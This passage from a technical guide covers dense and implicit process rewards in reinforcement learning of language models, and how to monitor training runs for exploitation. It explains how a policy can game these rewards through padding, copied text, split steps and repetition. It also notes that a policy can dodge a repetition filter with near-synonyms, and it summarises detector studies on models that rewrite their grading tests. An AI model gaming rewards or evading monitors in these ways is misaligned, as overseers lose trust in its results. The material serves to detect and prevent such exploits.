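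Some methods keep entropy up without adding a per-token reward that could accumulate over an answer. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the decline in entropy to the clipping in PPO and GRPO. The upper limit stops the update from further raising the probability of a successful token, which holds back rare tokens most and lowers entropy. The lower limit stops the update from further reducing the probability of an unsuccessful token, which raises entropy. Loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one therefore raises entropy. Their proof depends on language models concentrating probability on a few tokens, and their experiments on mathematics agree with it.

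In *What Broke & Why*, loosening the upper limit only delayed the search agent's entropy collapse. Entropy stayed in a stable range once training also skipped updates on the 0.02% of tokens that most strongly combined high probability with high advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly finds that tokens with a positive advantage cause most of the collapse, and changes their weight in the loss.

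The KL penalty is harder to make neutral to length if it has to stay in the reward. Dividing an answer's total KL by its length encourages filler, since adding 200 predictable tokens to 200 ordinary ones halves the average. Capping the total penalty per answer removes the constraint on later tokens. With a cap of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.005 per token, the penalty stops growing after 100 tokens, so longer answers lose no more reward, but the policy can also depart from the reference without penalty from then on. A cap above the total penalty on ordinary answers keeps the constraint, but also keeps the incentive to shorten answers. Moving the penalty into the loss with a constant divisor avoids this tradeoff, because it still pulls every token towards the reference without penalizing any token for the KL of the tokens that follow.

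Liu and colleagues drop the KL penalty. They argue that its purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. This argument applies only when verified outcomes are the sole reward. Adding PRM scores brings back a learned reward model, and with it the reason for the penalty.

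## Token rewards implied by probability ratios

The KL penalty penalizes the log ratio between the policy and a reference model, while an implicit reward uses the log ratio between a reward model and its own reference model to measure quality. The reward model starts as a copy of its reference model and then trains on answers marked right or wrong, so training checks only the total reward for the whole answer.

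### From whole-answer labels to token rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the reward for an answer $y$ as

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a scale, 0.05 in their experiments. They pass this number through the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns it into a probability, and train the reward model so that $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ predicts whether the answer is right. A reward of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance.

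As with the KL penalty, the log ratio for an answer is a sum with one term per token, and each token's reward is its own term:

$$r_t = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

Implicit reward models are appealing because they take less computation to train. Labelling steps by sampling continuations took 38.8 times as much computation as training on whole answers, and the implicit models still chose better among finished answers than models trained on such labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies implicit rewards to agents. It trains the ratio on pairs of attempts at the same task, so it needs only a preference between them.

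Yuan and colleagues justify reading the ratio token by token with an identity. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the token rewards up to token $t$. Then

$$q_t = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over the reference model's possible completions of the answer from that point. The proof uses the fact that $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is the reward model's probability for the full answer divided by the reference model's. Averaging over the reference model's completions cancels its probabilities for them and leaves the reward model's, which sum to one, so only the ratio for the text so far remains.

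This identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so $q_t$ can look like an estimate of how well the answer will turn out even if the token rewards are inaccurate. The average is also exponential, and a small $\beta$ gives the best continuations far more weight than an ordinary average would. If one continuation in a million has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the ordinary average is 0.000001, but the formula with $\beta = 0.05$ gives 0.31.

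Yuan and colleagues also had their reward models write solutions. Being good at choosing answers did not make the models good at writing them. The only reward model that solved more problems than before was the worst at choosing answers. The tokens that a reward model scores highly therefore do not necessarily lead to right answers.

### Where a policy could exploit the ratio

The loss would be the same whether the reward model put an answer's total reward on the first word, the decisive calculation or the phrase that introduces the result. If a phrase such as "let me verify" is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, the reward model can lower its loss by favouring that phrase. Suppose the reference model gives the phrase's first word a probability of 5% and the reward model gives it 20%. The word then gets a reward of 0.069 each time it appears. If the ratio stayed the same with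 repetition, the rewards for fifteen uses would add up to more than a verified reward of 1.

The ratio has no upper bound, but ordinary answers cannot get a high reward. Each model's probabilities over all possible answers sum to one, so the reward model can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely. If the reference solves a problem half the time, the reward model can at most double the probability of the right answers, which gives them an average reward of no more than 0.035. To get a reward of 1, an answer must be $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times more likely under the reward model than under the reference. Only text that the reference almost never writes can therefore get a high reward, and the reward model was trained on little or no such text.

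The effect on length depends on who writes the answers. At any position, the expected reward of the next token under a policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_t] = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_\phi)\right]$$

This is positive when the policy is closer to the reward model than to the reference, and negative when it is closer to the reference. The table gives the sign for four cases and the resulting pressure on length if the training code sums the token rewards. On-policy distillation, in the last row, trains a policy on its own answers to match a stronger teacher model $\pi_T$.

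| Token reward | Who writes the answers | Average reward per token | Predicted pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta \ln(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | A policy still equal to the reference | Zero or negative | Shorter |
| $\beta \ln(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | A policy that has come to match the reward model | Zero or positive | Longer |
| $\beta \ln(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ | $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy before the current update | Zero or negative | Shorter |
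| $\ln(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ | The policy, in on-policy distillation | Zero or negative | Shorter |

With a fixed reference, the pressure can reverse during a run. The distillation reward has the form of a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference, so its pressure disappears once the policy matches the teacher. All of this follows from the formulas, but nobody seems to have published a run in which a policy learned to repeat high-reward phrases under an implicit reward.

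### PRIME step by step

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which trains the policy and the implicit reward model together. The policy, the reward model and the reference all start as the same 7-billion-parameter model, which has already learned to imitate worked solutions. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks them. A mathematics answer earns 1 or 0, and code earns the share of tests it passes.
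2. The training code keeps only the prompts on which the policy's accuracy falls within a middle range.
3. The reward model and the reference read the remaining answers, and the code computes every token's reward.
4. The reward model trains on the same answers and their verified results.
5. The code combines the token rewards with the verified results into an advantage for each token.
6. A clipped PPO update changes the policy.

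The token rewards come from the reward model as it was before the update in step 4, so it always scores text it has not yet trained on. Cui and colleagues also tried recomputing the rewards after the update. The reward model became more accurate on those answers, but the policy's verified reward in training stayed about the same.

Leaving out discounting, the advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

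$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \left(r_s^i - b_i\right) + C^i - \bar{C}^{\,-i}$$

where $C^i$ is the verified reward, $\bar{C}^{\,-i}$ is its average over the other answers to the prompt, and $b_i$ is the average reward per token in those answers. The printed formula leaves out the division by length, but the description and the version for GRPO both include it.

Subtracting $b_i$ at every token makes the total deduction depend on the answer's length, a problem Cheng and colleagues also found with step rewards. Suppose the other answers each total −0.5 over 500 tokens, so that $b_i$ is −0.001. An answer with the same total and length nets 0. If the policy adds 500 copied tokens that both models predict with near certainty, those tokens earn about 0 and the total stays at −0.5, but the answer now nets +0.5, half the reward for being right. If the other answers average +0.001 per token, the same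 copying lowers the net reward by 0.5, and the policy gains by writing less. Cui and colleagues argue that any constant shift in the rewards for a prompt cancels in the advantage, but with this baseline it cancels only if the answers are equally long.

PRIME raised accuracy under every algorithm tested. The table shows average accuracy (%) on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 training steps. RLOO, the default algorithm, uses the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt as its baseline.

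| Algorithm | Verified outcome only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

A PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO alone, but PRIME needed about 40% as many steps to reach the same verified reward in training. A larger reward model did not help. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy was 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% for reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

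Other groups found smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of 0.9 points over rewarding verified answers alone. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with GRPO on the verified reward for four small models. PRIME was ahead by 0.7 and 0.9 points on two Qwen models and behind by 0.3 and 0.6 points on two Llama models.

### Whether the token credit does the work

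Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, with the running total of token rewards as the potential. One of their own experiments allows a check on that description. Let $v_t$ be the running total before token $t$. They used the implicit model in two ways, as a baseline and as a reward:

$$A_t^{\text{baseline}} = C - v_t \qquad\qquad A_t^{\text{reward}} = C + r_\phi(y) - v_t$$

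The baseline version is shaping with a final potential of zero, as the theorem requires. The reward version adds $r_\phi(y)$, the learned score of the whole answer. After 240 steps, REINFORCE reached 36.0% without the implicit model, 36.6% with it as a baseline and 37.8% with it as a reward. Two thirds of the gain therefore came with adding $r_\phi(y)$, which breaks the shaping guarantee.

These are single runs that differ by a point or two, so the split is uncertain, but they suggest that PRIME's benefit comes less from finding the decisive tokens than from adding a second, graded score for the whole answer. A policy can exploit that score as it can any learned outcome reward. The verified reward and the constant retraining of the reward model both limit the damage. However, Cui and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0 in every experiment, so no KL penalty keeps the policy near the text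 the reward model was trained on.

### Frozen and continually updated reward models

To test whether retraining matters, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit model on 500,000 additional answers from other language models. They kept its parameters frozen in one run and updated them every round in another. As the policy changed, the frozen model's accuracy at separating right answers from wrong ones started high and gradually fell, while the updated model's accuracy rose. The run with updates also ended with a higher verified reward and higher test accuracy.

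Cui and colleagues present this comparison as curves without printed values, but their main result includes related figures. A reward model that starts as an exact copy of the reference gives every token a reward of 0, so if it were never updated, the run would amount to RLOO on verified outcomes alone. The 41.0% against 36.9% therefore also compares updating that copy with freezing it. When both reward models were updated, the copy did better than the one trained on 500,000 extra answers. Cui and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained only on the policy's own answers suffers less from a mismatch in style.

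Updating the reward model can also hurt. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, plain updates on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model quickly reduced the reward model's accuracy to near chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The cause was an imbalance between right and wrong answers. On easy prompts nearly every answer is right, so the reward model learns little about what separates the two.

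Two changes fixed this, and each worked on its own. The first weights right answers by $1-\mu$ and wrong ones by $\mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of answers to the prompt that are right, so both groups have equal total weight. The second adds $\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$ to the score before the logistic function, so a ratio of zero predicts the prompt's usual success rate instead of 50%. Using both raised average accuracy on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.4% to 16.7%. PRIME's filter for prompts of middling difficulty presumably gives some of the same protection, so removing it would probably make the problem worse.

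### Sensitivity to wording

Cui and colleagues measured whether the reward model ranks whole answers correctly, which doesn't show what in the answers affects its scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same preferences. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the text instead of from token probabilities. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better of two answers higher.

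| Trained on | Tested on | Implicit (%) | Explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing over disagreeing replies | The same replies | 100 | 100 |
| Agreeing over disagreeing replies | Paraphrased replies | 2 | 100 |
| General chat | New chat answers | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | Held-out answers | 97.2 | 97.1 |
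| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 51.5 | 98.8 |

A score of 2% is far worse than guessing and means that the implicit models preferred disagreement almost every time the wording changed. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. Training that makes "Yes" more likely at the start of a reply makes every other opening less likely, including "Absolutely", and more plausible openings lose more probability. An explicit model can treat "Yes" and "Absolutely" alike because its internal representations of them are similar.

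Implicit reward models did better than explicit ones when moved from chat to mathematics and code, but they handle changes in wording less well, and wording is what a policy controls most easily. A policy could raise its reward by swapping a phrase for one with the same meaning, and a sound step in unfamiliar words could lose reward. Both effects are predictions, because Razin and colleagues tested rankings of complete answers and trained no policies. Retraining the reward model on the policy's current answers, as PRIME does, should reduce the problem for phrases the policy already uses.

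### Training the ratio on every prefix

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes a mismatch between how an implicit reward model trains and how a policy uses it. Training constrains the total for a finished answer, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of unfinished ones. The paper's remedy is to train the model at every prefix, meaning the text up to a given token. It averages the log ratio over the tokens so far,

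$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

and trains $\sigma(\bar{v}_t)$ to predict the final result at every $t$. Right answers have to score above a margin $m$ and wrong ones below $-m$. The average keeps long prefixes from getting extreme scores merely because they contain more terms. The reward model also can't leave all the credit to a closing phrase, because the loss already applies to the text before it.

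Every prefix of a failed answer gets the label "wrong", even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The label only shows whether one continuation succeeded, so it is informative only across many answers with similar openings.

The table compares ordinary implicit models with prefix-trained ones. The F1 columns show how well each model finds errors in ProcessBench solutions, whose format differs from the training answers. The last two columns give the policy's average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO, with and without the prefix-trained rewards.

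| Base model | F1, ordinary | F1, prefix-trained | Accuracy, verified only | Accuracy, with prefix-trained rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Prefix training helped much less with choosing among finished answers, where accuracy on Qwen3-8B rose only from 46.7% to 46.8%. That fits the diagnosis, since ordinary training already constrains the total reward. Poorly placed credit also hurt policy training. Adding ordinary implicit rewards to GRPO lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 14.5% to 13.3%.

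An implicit model scores every possible next token, not just the one the policy wrote, and the paper's method uses these scores to update likely alternatives as well. This raised accuracy by a further 0.1 to 1.4 points on the four models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 16.7% with the current policy as the reference, against 15.2% with the starting model. Cui and colleagues had found little difference between the two references in PRIME.

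Even after prefix training, a single token's reward barely predicts whether a solution succeeds. The paper cut solutions off at random points, tried five likely next tokens at each, and completed each branch once. Across 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's reward and the final result was 0.02, no more than chance would produce. One completion is a noisy measure, and a single token rarely decides a solution. The paper therefore treats the rewards as a local nudge towards text that the reward model prefers, which a policy can follow without reasoning any better.

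The remedy also leaves part of the mismatch in place, because the reward model trains on an average, while the policy's reward is still the log ratio of each token, and these add up. If training keeps the average for right answers above $m$, their totals rise with length. The paper limits this by standardising the token rewards across the answers to a prompt and by keeping the verified reward.

Standardising can reward filler. In eight of the paper's training runs, the average log ratio per token was between −0.02 and −0.20. Subtracting a negative average gives a positive reward to any token to which the two models assign about the same probability, and copied text consists largely of such tokens. A hand-editing test would miss this if it scored the answers outside a training batch, because a copied passage gets a reward of about 0 until the training code subtracts the batch average.

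## Monitoring a training run for exploitation

Some exploits appear only during training, because they depend on the other answers in the batch or on text that only a trained policy writes. The hand-editing test can miss these, so the designer also needs to monitor the run.

### What to log

The most important plot shows the average dense reward alongside verified accuracy on held-out problems. If the reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. The designer should log the dense reward before standardising it, because a standardised reward always averages zero. They should also measure accuracy with both greedy decoding and sampling, since one figure can collapse while the other barely moves.

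A flat reward is not a warning by itself, because the held-out score can keep rising. In the terminal-agent run of Yang and colleagues, the average reward levelled off after about 50 training steps, but the held-out score rose from about 56% to 64.0% over the next 60. Small changes in the held-out score also mean little. In the same run, it moved between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60, about as much as repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint varied. On a 500-problem test, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

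Measures of the text change sooner and take almost no extra compute, because the training code already has the answers. They are most informative together. Padding and splitting both raise the number of steps and lower the tokens per step, but padding makes the whole answer longer, while splitting leaves its length about the same. If answers grow while tokens per step stay constant, the policy may be copying whole steps.

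Averages can hide the start of an exploit. Suppose answers average 600 tokens and 2% of them start reaching the 8,192-token limit. The average rises to about 750, which could look like ordinary growth, while the share of answers cut off at the limit rises from 0 to 2%. The designer should log that share and the longest and shortest few percent of answers, separately for right and wrong answers.

Copied text can lower the average entropy of an answer even when the policy is no more certain about the other tokens. If 400 ordinary tokens average 0.3 nats and the policy adds 400 copied tokens that it predicts with near certainty, the average falls to about 0.15. A fall in entropy together with a rise in repetition therefore suggests copying more than a loss of exploration.

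For agents, the log should include turns per attempt, the share of attempts that submit a result, and the share that run out of budget. It should also count attempts that the training code discards. Yang and colleagues started more attempts than they needed and cancelled the slowest. In one step this removed 48 of 561 attempts, so averages over the rest understate how long the agent works. A fault elsewhere can also increase the number of turns, as happened when the agent's faulty summaries made it repeat finished work.

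### Two measures of repetition

Cheng and colleagues measure repetition by comparing suffixes, where a suffix is the text from some character to the end. If two suffixes begin with the same long stretch, the answer contains that stretch twice. They take their code from the open-source project Open-Reasoner-Zero and describe the measure only in words. A standard way to turn it into a number is to sort the $n$ suffixes of a text with $n$ characters alphabetically, let $\ell_i$ be the length of the beginning that suffixes $i$ and $i+1$ share, and compute

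$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{n(n+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ell_i$$

For the text "abab", the sorted suffixes are "ab", "abab", "b" and "bab". Neighbours share 2, 0 and 1 leading characters, so the score is 3/10.

With this formula, a single copied run that makes up a share $c$ of the text scores about $c^2$. Cheng and colleagues call an answer highly repetitive if it scores above 0.2, which corresponds to a copied run of about 45% of the text. Ten equally long copied passages that together make up half the text would score only about 0.025.

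In the repeat score of Zhang and colleagues, the share of repeated sequences of $n$ words (punctuation marks count as words) is

$$\text{Repetition-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{total number of sequences}}$$

and the score is the larger of Repetition-2 and Repetition-3. In practice this is nearly always Repetition-2, because text that repeats three words in a row also repeats the pairs inside them.

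The two measures can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues report a failed answer that repeats the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" under a new number each time. If a policy did this for 200 lines, the changing numbers would interrupt every exact match, so the suffix score would be below 0.01, while the word-pair score would be about 0.8. However, the word-pair score rises with length even in good writing, because pairs such as "of the" recur, so it needs to be compared with the scores of normal answers of similar length.

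Neither measure detects stock text that appears once per answer, or an argument restated in new words. Comparing answers to different prompts reveals the stock text, because those answers should share few long passages.

### The collapse at step 365

Cheng and colleagues' run with doubled step rewards shows most clearly how quickly repetition can ruin training. Each training step used 512 answers for one update.

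Before step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but training stayed healthy. At step 361, the verifier first accepted answers that reached the length limit and answers that were highly repetitive. At step 365, rewards and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply. Length and repetition kept climbing in both right and wrong answers until about step 380.

The policy thus collapsed within five updates of the first accepted repetitive answers. An answer can reach the length limit and still pass if it states the result and then keeps writing. The length of these answers may explain why the collapse was so fast. If the loss averages over all tokens in the batch, one answer of 8,192 tokens counts as much as about fourteen answers of 600.

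Repetition in the accepted answers was the useful warning sign, and averaging it over all answers would have obscured it. Repetition in the wrong answers was a poor warning because it had been high for some time without harm.

### When to check, stop and restore

An evaluation every ten steps would have missed this collapse, because the run still looked normal at step 360, and by step 370 it was too late. The text measures therefore have to run on every training batch and be able to pause the run automatically. Held-out accuracy can be measured every ten steps, as Yang and colleagues did, and more often at the start. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, reports that exploitation usually appears early and can cause a sudden collapse from which the policy never recovers, so waiting for a collapsed run to improve is unlikely to work.

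One sensible rule is to pause training when accepted answers that are cut off or highly repetitive appear in two consecutive updates, after none had appeared before. This rule would have paused Cheng and colleagues' run at step 362. The designer should also pause training when the dense reward rises while held-out accuracy falls by more than its usual variation at two consecutive evaluations, or when the dense reward reaches its maximum, as it did in *ScalePRM* while accuracy fell to almost nothing. A false alarm delays training by the time it takes to read a few dozen answers, starting with those that have the highest returns.

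Some collapses are more gradual. In *PAPO* (2026), a policy trained only on a process reward model reached 44.0% accuracy in 300 steps, and then its answers began to grow longer. Accuracy fell to 29.6% by about step 600 and to 2.4% within another 100 steps, while the reward reached 1.0. The growth in answer length was visible about 300 steps before the final drop.

In this run, a checkpoint from just before the crash would restore a policy that had already lost a third of its accuracy. The right choice is the last checkpoint before the earliest warning sign, here around step 300. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, Cheng and colleagues would have gone back to step 350.

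Yang and colleagues saved only the model's weights, every ten steps, and accepted that after a crash they would have to restart instead of resuming. To resume properly, a designer also needs the optimiser's state, the critic under PPO, and the reward model if it trains alongside the policy. A restored policy still has the same incentive to exploit the same reward, so the designer has to change the reward, and should add the new exploit to the hand-editing test before resuming.

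### Why a filter becomes a new target

Cheng and colleagues found that filtering out repetitive answers helped little, because the policy switched to near-synonyms. A filter can even speed up such a switch. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct but repetitive. Without a filter, each earns 1 and the other seven average 1, so every advantage from the verified reward is 0. If the filter catches four of them and gives them 0, each of the other four earns 1 against an average of 3/7 for the rest of the group. That advantage of +0.57 reinforces the wording the filter missed.

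Filtering on a measure also makes it less useful for monitoring, because its value then falls whether the policy stops repeating itself or only hides the repetition better. A designer who uses a filter should keep at least one other measure out of the reward, for instance by filtering on the suffix score and only logging the word-pair score. Simple filters still have some use against crude exploits. *Chart-RVR* gives zero reward to answers with more than five line breaks in a row, although a policy could presumably avoid this by writing something between them. It is safer to stop the run when the alarm goes off and then remove the incentive than to rely on a filter.

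### What automatic detectors catch

Most published detection rates come from exploits in code or chat, such as a model rewriting the tests that grade it. Nobody seems to have published rates for padding, splitting or omission under step rewards, so the existing rates are only a rough guide to how often monitors would detect these exploits.

- *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets. Off-the-shelf language models scored between 0.817 and 0.962 on its main open-ended test. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing. The four strongest models did worse on two datasets of long tool-using attempts.
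- *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 2% of honest answers. In one comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of the exploits by one model and 61% of those by a group of models with different prior training. The gap came mostly from which tasks each model exploited.
- *hacktrace* (2026) compared training labels on programming problems where the model could edit the tests. Detectors that learned only from successful exploits scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognising attempts. Detectors that learned from the behaviour itself, successful or not, scored between 0.962 and 0.998.

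The last result suggests labelling padding as padding, whether or not it raised the return in that answer. In a batch of 512 answers, the 2% threshold flags about ten honest ones, so a single flag means little and the designer should track the share of answers flagged. An alarm set at twenty flags would rarely go off by chance if the answers were independent. A detector that catches 86% of exploits would reach twenty flags once about 2% of answers were exploits, and one that catches 61% would reach it at about 3%.

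Setting a monitor's threshold requires examples from the task being trained. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used a large language model as a judge and allowed 5% false alarms, but could not calibrate the judge accurately without data from the training environment. The paper also warns that training against a detector could teach a policy to evade it, as happened with the repetition filter.

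Detectors can read the model's internal activations instead of its text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of exploitation often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output. The experiments cover only one benchmark, so it is too early to base a stopping rule on this method.

### From symptom to remedy

The table lists patterns in the log with the most likely cause and the first thing to try.

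| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, fewer tokens per step, longer answers | Padding under a sum of positive step scores | Clip |
| More steps, fewer tokens per step, same length | Splitting to raise the share of correct steps | Set step boundaries outside the policy's control |
| Step count falls to one, length holds | A baseline or divisor that depends on the step count | A token-level baseline with a constant divisor |
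| Very short answers, high dense reward | Min-form credit or never-positive rewards, with high scores for openings | Verified outcome reward on every problem |
| Accepted answers cut off or repetitive | A verifier that ignores text after the result | Reject text after the final answer and lower the step weight |
| Reward at its maximum, accuracy near zero | A scorer that judges an appended, easier problem | Require exactly one final answer |
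| Length and entropy rise together | An entropy bonus in the reward | Move the bonus to the loss and adapt its coefficient |
| Wrong answers grow much faster than right ones | GRPO's division by answer length | A constant divisor |
| Higher precision, fewer correct claims, more refusals | A factuality reward without coverage | Add recall against a fixed checklist |
| More copied text under implicit rewards | Subtracting a negative average at every token | A baseline that does not grow with length |
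| More turns, fewer submitted results | Rewards for each turn of an agent | Fade the turn reward to zero |

Giving rewards only on success is too strict for agents that still fail every attempt. *What Broke & Why* recommends always keeping safety and format rewards on, and rewarding progress only when a program confirms that the task's state has changed. Efficiency rewards should depend on success, loosely at first and strictly once the agent sometimes succeeds.

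When two rows fit the same log, the designer can take twenty suspicious answers and undo one change at a time, for example by removing the copied steps, merging the split ones or finishing the abandoned solution. The designer then recomputes the returns with the training code. If undoing a change consistently lowers the return without making the answers worse, the policy is probably earning reward from that change.
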